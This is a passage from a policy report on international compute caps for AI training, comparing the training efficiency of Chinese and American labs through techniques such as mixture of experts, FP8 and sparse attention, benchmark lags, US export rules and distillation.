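Josephson argues that the methods behind V3, including mixture of experts, work best at large scale. If so, a low ceiling would take away part of the benefit. But this part of the argument rests on a review of earlier work, because his team did not test mixture of experts and ran its own experiments on a model with only 165 million parameters. V3 used only about three times the compute allowed by the lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, so most of the gain seems unlikely to disappear under that ceiling.

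Later models extend this design. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 896 experts and selects 16 of them for each token. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, according to *Kimi K3*, the model's download page on Hugging Face. Each training token therefore takes 3.25 times as much compute as it did for K2. Training K3 would have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than it used for K2.

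Moonshot says in its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), that K3's design and its better data and training methods together improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. Such a gain would help under a FLOP cap, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what used to take 2.5 × 10²⁴. But the figure is Moonshot's own, and it compares K3 only with the company's earlier model.

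DeepSeek offers somewhat better evidence of progress in the same direction. In DeepSeek's own tests, the untuned version of V4-Flash beat the untuned version of V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, despite using about a third as many parameters per token. V3.2 is an updated model of the same size as V3. By the rule of thumb, V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than the original V3. DeepSeek credits better data and training methods as well as the architecture. One of the changes was Muon, a method of adjusting parameters during training. DeepSeek says it reaches a given result in fewer steps. Moonshot also trained K2 with a version of Muon.

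### Getting more out of each chip

DeepSeek's other well-known training methods made the chips work faster without changing the number of operations. For V3, DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit number format called FP8 instead of the usual 16-bit format. This halved the memory each number took and, in theory, doubled the speed of the chips.

At low precision, rounding errors can build up until training fails. A single very large value can make the software store all the values around it too coarsely, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800's fastest circuits kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on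 about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training.

Chips also lose time waiting for data. Mixture of experts makes this worse, because the experts a token needs are often on other machines. For V3, moving the data would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of data through the model from both ends at once and pairs them up, so a chip can compute for one batch while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

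V3's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. If the overlap completely hid a delay that would otherwise have kept the chips waiting half the time, pre-training would have taken about 108 days without it. The total would have been 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way.

These methods were good engineering, but V3's chips still did only about as many operations per second as Llama's, which had faster links and ran a simpler model in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's work on communication and precision seems mostly to have offset the disadvantages of the H800 and of mixture of experts.

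Hiding the communication delay may be the method's most useful feature under a hardware cap, because Chinese laboratories restricted to Huawei chips, with their slower networks, would gain a lot from it. DeepSeek refined the method for V4 by splitting the model's experts into small groups, so that some compute while others send or receive data. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times when running models, and up to 1.96 times where delays matter most. These gains may not carry over in full to pre-training.

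### Cheaper to run

When a language model writes a reply, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. This data, called the key-value cache, can fill much of a chip's memory when texts are long or many people use the model at once. V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the data for each token into a much shorter list of numbers and reconstructs what it needs from that list. A chip can then serve more users or handle longer texts.

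MLA does little to reduce the operations in pre-training. Josephson estimated that multi-query attention, an older way of shrinking the cache, gave no gain in training (1x).

Sparse attention saves operations as well as memory. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In some layers, DeepSeek's V4 models merge the stored data for every four tokens into one entry. A fast scoring step then picks out the most relevant entries, and the model attends only to those. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro would have about 250,000 merged entries and attend to 1,024 of them. Other layers merge 128 tokens at a time and attend to all the resulting entries, which gives the model a rough view of the whole text. The most recent 128 tokens also remain available unmerged.

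DeepSeek estimates that, at a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed. It puts V4-Flash at 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache. The savings would be much smaller for a short question.

Sparse attention saves computation mostly when people use the model, but it also saves some of the training computation that a per-run cap would count. DeepSeek switched to sparse attention once it had lengthened V4's training texts to 64,000 tokens, and kept it for the rest of training. At that length, ordinary attention can take more operations than the rest of the model.

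DeepSeek's next model cut running costs further. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing, and it stores its main cache in 4-bit numbers.

Moonshot stores each of K3's weights, or parameters, in 4 bits, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes instead of the 5.6 that a 16-bit version would need. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so Moonshot simulated the rounding during training to let the weights adjust. All Things How describes the same approach for the 4-bit version of an earlier model, Kimi K2.6.

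K3's training used 4-bit numbers only from fine-tuning onward, so they saved none of the operations in pre-training, which is normally most of the run. People sometimes call such models "native 4-bit", which suggests that the whole run used 4-bit numbers, but K3's did not. DeepSeek also stores V4's experts in 4-bit form. It says that current chips process them no faster than 8-bit ones, but that future chips could be a third more efficient.

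### How the rules would count these savings

The table assumes a per-run ceiling that counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and a hardware cap that rates chips by their 16-bit speed.

| Technique | Mainly saves | Under a per-run ceiling | Under a hardware cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | FLOP | helps | helps |
| Muon | FLOP | helps | helps |
| FP8 training | chip time and memory | no help | helps |
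| Overlapping communication | chip time | no help | helps |
| MLA | memory when running the model | almost no help | frees chips that serve users |
| Sparse attention | FLOP and memory on long texts | helps if the training texts are long | helps, mostly in running the model |
| 4-bit weights | memory when running the model | no help | frees chips that serve users |

A limit on total compute would have different effects from a hardware cap because it would count the operations used to run models. Sparse attention reduces the number of operations, so it would let a country do more within the limit, while FP8 and better communication would only let the country reach the limit sooner.

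FP8 is the entry most sensitive to how negotiators write the rule. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, V3's total would fall from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to as little as 1.65 × 10²⁴, and FP8 would help under a per-run ceiling after all. If a hardware cap rated chips by their 8-bit speed, an H100 would use up twice as much of the allowance as under a 16-bit rating. That would cancel the benefit of FP8, and a lab that still trained in 16-bit would waste half its allowance. Developers already make such adjustments. DeepSeek, for example, gives its 27 percent figure for V4-Pro in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs".

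Some memory-saving methods would be a disadvantage under a strict FLOP ceiling. To save memory while training V3, DeepSeek discarded certain intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. This made sense for a company short of good chips, but an inspector who counted every operation would count those calculations twice. The inspector would also have to decide whether to count work that a developer discards when training goes wrong. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier point while training V3, but it sometimes did with V4, whose training was less stable.

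The treaty would also have to define what counts as a single training run. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The original training and the additional training each took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of about 5.9 × 10²⁴. A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would allow K2.5 if the two stages were counted separately and forbid it if they were added together. V4 raises a similar problem, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to imitate them. A ceiling that covered only the final model would miss the compute used to train the specialists. Neither method is secret, and American laboratories could benefit from the same loose accounting.

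### Prices and training times

The public mostly sees prices, which are a poor guide to how efficiently a lab uses training compute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a discount product. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If its claim of a 2.5-fold gain is right, K3 used training compute much more efficiently than K2 did, but the price doesn't show this.

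Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to training. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed and stored, and says that such input makes up over 90 percent of the total in coding work. At 90 percent, the average input price would be $0.57, less than a fifth of the list price. A company can also lower its prices by accepting less profit or paying less to rent chips.

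Training time is a better guide than price, but it can also mislead, because slower communication between chips would have lengthened V3's training without adding to its FLOP total. A low price or a short training run therefore doesn't show that a lab would have an advantage under a compute cap. Showing that requires comparing how many operations the lab and its rivals need to reach the same level of capability.

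## Do Chinese labs get more capability from the same compute?

A fair test would compare a Chinese model and an American model that are equally capable, came out at about the same time, and have known training compute. If the Chinese model took less compute to train, its developer probably had better methods. The release dates matter because methods improve everywhere, so a newer model should need less compute whoever trains it. Capability should be measured on benchmarks that neither developer trained its model for. Both models should also get the same amount of compute to answer the benchmark questions, because a model that reasons for longer usually scores higher.

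The most direct test would compare the training compute of a Chinese and an American model that are equally capable and were released at about the same time. Very few pairs come close to this, because American companies mostly keep their training compute secret and the best Chinese models tend to match American models that are several months older. Most of the evidence is therefore about how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Estimating an efficiency advantage from that lag also requires knowing how much compute each model used and how fast methods improved in the months between them.

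### How far behind are Chinese models?

The longest record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It gives more weight to benchmarks that are harder or that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model on the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

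The lag for any one model is less certain than the average lag. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scores 144.6 on the index, with a confidence interval of 141.0 to 147.2. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI's models have gained about 14 points a year on the index. At that pace, an error of three points would change the lag by about two and a half months.

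The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, got a similar result with its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

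CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on θ − δ. It estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to the five subjects the benchmarks cover. It then compared the trends in ability of the best American and best Chinese models.

V4 Pro scored within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on six of the nine benchmarks, but trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. Two of those three are private: a set of abstract puzzles and PortBench, in which the model rewrites software in another programming language. CAISI built the third from existing hacking challenges.

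One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned V4 to do well on public benchmarks. But some of those benchmarks were also too easy to show much difference between the two models, which both scored at least 96 percent on all three mathematics tests.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was skeptical of CAISI and said it probably has a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. However, outsiders can't rerun the private tests, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a sample of the tasks.

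DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. The gap was smaller on its benchmark results, which CAISI read as putting V4 level with American models two months older.

The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI's index places Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When CAISI (2025) tested both, K2 Thinking did worse on all three hacking and software engineering tests but clearly better on three tests of science and mathematics.

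The evidence on Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, is thinner. scaling01 used early benchmark results to estimate its score on Epoch AI's index, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or 6.1 months behind when comparing the two countries' trend lines. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same methods gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using the trend lines. scaling01 trusts the longer lag more because agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strongest, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

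Government testers have examined K3 only for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The assessment doesn't convert these results into a lag in months.

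According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK institute had earlier found that on hacking tasks, models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The UK figures show the gap narrowing, but CAISI's show it widening, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

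Most of these figures are based on models' release dates, which may understate the American lead. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch in April 2026, and suspects that American companies are holding back their most capable models. The gap also depends on whether one measures back to the American model that a Chinese model has matched, or forward to when Chinese models will match a better one. K3 may match an American model that is five months old, but scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level only in March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

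### How fast do methods improve?

A developer that trains a model eight months after a rival can use eight more months of published research. Anyone estimating Chinese labs' efficiency has to subtract this benefit, and researchers disagree widely about its size.

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. Their figure is a better guide to past progress than to current progress, because developers have improved post-training a great deal since then. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year, using models released between 2023 and 2025.

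The MIRI researcher picked a level of capability and found the first model to reach it. He then looked for later models that reached the same level with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through these models to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell. He repeated this for a range of capability levels. The median estimate was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold.

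The MIRI estimate is so much higher than threefold partly because it includes post-training and measures catching up. A developer trying to match an existing model knows that the goal is achievable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the stronger model's outputs. None of this helps the leader reach a new level.

Some of the difference probably isn't real progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the popular benchmarks. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores without being counted in their training compute. The results for individual levels also varied widely, from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year.

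One critic thought that two American models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, distorted the result because they had used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. The researcher's overall estimate was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 200-fold.

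Subtracting the higher rates could hide part of any Chinese advantage, even though those rates seem suited to a Chinese laboratory catching up with an older American model. DeepSeek's own models were among the record-setters in the MIRI analysis, so if Chinese laboratories are unusually efficient, their skill has pushed up a rate that the subtraction treats as available to everyone. Subtracting the threefold rate instead would overstate the advantage, because post-training improvements that American laboratories have also made would count as Chinese gains.

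### From a lag to an efficiency advantage

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American model that is eight months older and used ten times as much compute. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 3^(8/12), or about 2.1, in eight months, so an American lab starting eight months later would have needed 10/2.1, or about 4.8, times as much compute as the Chinese lab. This ratio is the implied Chinese efficiency advantage, the variable *a* in this report's earlier model.

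In general, if the older model used *R* times as much compute, methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, and the lag is *m* months, then *a* = *R* / *g*^(*m*/12).

The table applies this formula to the example and to three real pairs of models. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except for V4 Pro's, which is the earlier rule-of-thumb estimate.

| American and Chinese model | Compute ratio | Months apart | *a* at 3x a year | *a* at 6x | *a* at 16x | *a* at 60x |
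|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.8 | 8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.3 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the invented example, the same facts imply that Chinese laboratories are almost five times as efficient as American ones or two-thirds as efficient, depending only on how fast methods are assumed to improve. The length of the lag also matters. If methods improve 16-fold a year, lengthening the lag from eight months to ten, to allow for American models that were finished but not yet public, would eliminate the Chinese advantage.

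The compute ratio has to compare the Chinese model with the older American model it matches. Suppose American training runs are ten times as large as Chinese ones today and grow fivefold a year. The matching American model, which is eight months older, then used only about 3.4 times as much compute as the Chinese one. The implied efficiency advantage is 1.6-fold at the threefold rate and almost nothing at the sixfold rate. An estimate that combines today's compute gap with a lag in months and finds a big efficiency advantage is therefore probably too high.

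GPT-5 and V4 Pro come closest to the invented example, because CAISI judged them similar in capability. But Epoch AI calls its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 speculative, and the estimate for V4 Pro leaves out post-training. If GPT-5 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, every value of *a* in that row would double.

The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of R1 is the best evidence for a Chinese advantage. Their scores on Epoch AI's index are almost identical, at 141.6 and 141.8, and they are only three months apart, so the choice of rate makes less difference. But Epoch AI could only place Claude's compute within a ninefold range, and across that range and all four rates, the advantage could be anywhere from nothing to 19-fold.

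OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on August 5, 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.1, released 16 days later, best fit the conditions for a fair test. Epoch AI is confident in both compute figures, and V3.1 took about a quarter less compute. V3.1 scored a point lower on the index, well within the margin of error, but beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's 2025 table. Any efficiency advantage DeepSeek had was small.

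The answer depends on which Chinese model is compared. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 11 days before gpt-oss-120b, and Epoch AI estimates that the two models took almost exactly the same amount of compute. Qwen scored 5.6 points higher, which is nearly five months of progress at OpenAI's usual pace. However, OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and may have kept its best methods for the models it sells.

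Early in 2025, most people compared R1 with another reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI is confident in its estimate of R1's training compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's, so any claim about how many times more efficient R1 was depends on a guess about o1. Most other recent comparisons also depend on guesses, because Epoch AI lists the training compute of most closed American models as unknown.

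American labs also differ widely in how much capability they get from the same compute. xAI released Grok 3 a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3 took more than ten times as much training compute and scored three points lower. R1, released a month before Grok 3, scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Much of that gap is between xAI and other American companies, so the comparison overstates any Chinese advantage, and a single national figure for efficiency hides most of this variation.

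### The case for a Chinese advantage

The newsletter Exponential View argues that Chinese labs have an "efficiency moat". It puts China two to three years behind in compute but only six to eight months behind in models.

This argument is stronger than the overall compute gap suggests, if "behind in compute" refers to the size of training runs. Suppose the largest Chinese runs today are the size of American runs from two years ago, and American runs grow fivefold a year. A Chinese model that matches a seven-month-old American one then used about a tenth as much compute. This implies that Chinese labs have about a fivefold advantage in efficiency if methods improve threefold a year, and a slight disadvantage if they improve 60-fold. If China is three years behind in compute, the advantage is more than fourfold even at the 60-fold rate.

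Some Chinese training runs are that far behind in size. V4 Pro, from April 2026, seems to have used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. American developers can also train small models that outperform the largest models of 2023. For example, gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 14 points higher. But American developers also have enough chips to train much larger models, so the size of their largest runs isn't a good measure of how much compute they need.

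It is also unclear whether recent Chinese gains came from needing less compute. Moonshot's K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the benchmarks Moonshot chose, but scaling01 points out that K3 is probably the larger model. This comparison is tentative because scaling01 inferred Opus's size from a remark by the head of another company. K3's total size also doesn't determine its training compute, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Still, K3's results may owe as much to its size as to its methods.

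Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep expecting China to catch up even though evaluations consistently show it behind. She adds that a shortage of compute leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to recruit people working in the United States. If she is right, any efficiency advantage Chinese labs have would be hard to maintain. But a persistent lag doesn't rule out such an advantage, because a lab could get more capability from each FLOP and still trail a rival with far more compute.

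Qian also cites figures that make all of these comparisons harder. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55 percent by late 2026. It projects that pre-training will fall from 67 percent to 7 percent over the same period. Compute estimates based on parameters and training data mainly count pre-training, so they miss a growing share of the total. If American companies do much more post-training than Chinese ones, the true compute ratio is larger than the table shows, and so is the apparent Chinese advantage. However, Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models get some of the benefit of that post-training without using the compute themselves.

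The evidence is consistent with anything from rough parity to a severalfold Chinese advantage. A small American advantage is also possible if catching up is as easy as the highest estimates suggest. A 1.3-fold advantage would be enough for China to lead under the lowest proposed ceilings. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need a fourfold advantage, which only the comparisons more favorable to China support.

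### The rule on overseas data centers

New American restrictions on renting chips abroad will take compute away from some Chinese labs and may produce better evidence on this question. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) says the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, aims to stop companies from using overseas data centers to get around existing export controls.

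The rule requires suppliers to get a license before they provide advanced chips for any data center they know will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the compute threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among connected sites. The rule also covers chips an operator already has if it later starts using them for Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies.

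The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Running at 35 percent of peak speed, they would take nearly five months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and about 14 months to train one like V4 Pro. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments or small models without triggering the rule, but it would struggle to train a flagship model.

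The rule could take away a large part of the compute of companies that rely on rented chips, but not immediately. VOA (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, and that BIS will decide case by case.

Reports of the effects so far rely on anonymous sources. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, according to a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. One source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, but expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute. One source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

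These reports are so far weak evidence about the rule itself. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, and a source attributed this partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. Moonshot's 12-month figure is a worst-case forecast, and the company is already looking for chips to rent in Europe. Compute was also short before the rule. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that a lack of capacity had helped slow their research and model releases over the past year.

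Even a long delay wouldn't show that Chinese labs are inefficient, because in the simple model of a cap, halving a developer's compute reduces its capability by the same amount however efficient it is. The rule can test the argument Brookings made after DeepSeek's breakthrough, that scarcity leads to better methods. If Chinese models stay the same distance behind the American frontier with much less compute, their developers must have improved their methods faster than the Americans did, or found help elsewhere.

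Distillation is the main reason it will be hard to judge whether Chinese labs get more capability from the same compute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. As Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to collect their models' answers, Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models, according to one of the Reuters sources. Chinese companies are therefore losing some training data and some chips at nearly the same time. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen calls the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term.

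Timing may help separate the effects of distillation and overseas compute. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation should have an effect sooner, because it disrupts the post-training of updates between major releases. Losing overseas compute should mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, weaker updates in early 2027 would suggest that distillation had mattered, while missing or undersized flagship models later that year would suggest a lack of chips.

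Comparing companies could also help separate the effect of losing rented chips from the effect of tighter controls on distillation. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If the loss of rented chips is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek. Tighter controls on distillation should instead hurt any company that relied on it, wherever its chips are.

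DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, may be especially useful for this comparison. DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, so the rule should affect it less than Kimi K4. If DeepSeek publishes V5's parameters and training data, as it did for V3 and V4, outsiders could estimate its training compute. They would still need an American developer to publish the same information for a model of similar capability and date.

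## Do efficiency gains stay with the side that makes them?

A better method gives a country an advantage under a cap only until its rival adopts it. Once both use it, the ratio between their effective compute returns to what it was before.

The size of a lasting advantage depends on how fast each side invents and how long its inventions take to reach the other. Suppose Chinese inventions multiply efficiency by *c* each year and reach American labs after *x* years, while American inventions multiply it by *u* each year and reach Chinese labs after *y* years. Each side then lacks only the inventions that have not yet reached it, so China's efficiency advantage is *a* = *c*^*x* / *u*^*y*.

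Suppose each country's inventions double efficiency every year. Chinese labs publish theirs, and American labs use them within three months, but American inventions take nine months to leak out. Then *a* is 2^0.25 / 2^0.75, or about 0.7, so the United States is more efficient. Even if Chinese inventions quadrupled efficiency every year, *a* would be only 0.84. These numbers are made up, and the formula ignores inventions that both sides make independently. Still, a country can invent more than its rival and be less efficient if its inventions reach the rival sooner than the rival's reach it.

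### Three ways to catch up with less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up with them. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to catch up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the company with less compute much more than it helps its rivals.

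There is a reasonable case for the first route. DeepSeek invented MLA and GRPO, the latter a method for training models by trial and error. A lab short of compute also has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a leading lab loses far more if such an idea spoils one of its huge training runs.

Even so, Epoch AI thinks the richer labs probably invent new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with more compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI concedes that those companies may not have needed much compute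 to come up with these ideas, which makes their track record weaker evidence.

Developers can quickly build rivals to a new AI system. Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival with little public information about the original. The team's system scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2 percent, and used about half as much compute. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with its own model, R1, within months, and Epoch AI speculates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute.

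A lab that copies still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leading labs keep advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. Rich labs also copy. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the o1 announcement.

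Epoch AI takes the third route, distillation, most seriously. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Considering all three routes together, it concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference, though it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a surprise.

This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a compute cap. An equal cap would remove the tenfold gap in compute, so even a small efficiency gain could put a Chinese lab ahead. However, Epoch AI thinks only invention gives a follower a chance to pass the leader. Copying and distillation mainly help a lab catch up.

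### How methods travel

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their model weights and methods, and American developers pay attention. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, praised a technical report on the architecture of Moonshot's Kimi in March 2026, and later compared Grok 4.6 with Kimi K3 when he previewed it.

Methods also spread from the United States to China. DeepSeek, for example, built V3's mixture-of-experts design on work that Google researchers had published years earlier. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions between rich labs and poorer ones. Movement between the United States and China probably helps the United States more, though, because the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

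The leading American labs now publish much less. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get more from its compute, often worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. A company that had kept three 1.2x gains and two 2x gains secret could be up to seven times as efficient as its papers suggest, although such gains usually overlap, so their combined effect is less than their product.

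This secrecy distorts who gets credit for new methods. When DeepSeek publishes one, outsiders count it as a Chinese innovation, but they can't tell whether OpenAI had already been using it for a year. A long list of techniques in Chinese papers is therefore poor evidence that Chinese labs are more efficient.

It is less clear that secrecy makes Chinese labs look more efficient in comparisons of capability and compute. A secret method still improves the model, so outsiders would see more capability per FLOP if they knew how much compute the model used. For closed models like GPT-5, they have to guess the compute, and their guesses could be too high or too low, so secrecy adds more uncertainty than bias. Comparisons with Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-120b probably do overstate the relative efficiency of Chinese labs, since neither model is likely to represent the best American practice.

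### Methods that need scale

Even when both sides know a method, they may not gain equally from it. Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If American runs are bigger, these methods widen the American lead.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), using small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. (Josephson, one of the team, gave a single size of 165 million in an earlier summary.) They trained each version for 50,000 steps on the same kind of web text, adding one technique at a time to a plain baseline, and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the same error. A gain of 2 means the technique halved the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it made training less efficient.

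| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first two techniques as dependent on compute because they hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one. They class the others as independent of compute because they helped both models.

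The experiment only weakly supports this division. Neither of the supposedly scale-dependent techniques produced a gain at either size, so the evidence that they help in large models comes from earlier studies. The combined gain from the other techniques fell by almost half as the model grew, which is odd for methods that are supposed to work equally well at any scale. The sparse attention results also seem to contain a mistake. The larger model ended with a lower error with sparse attention than without it, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1, not 0.96.

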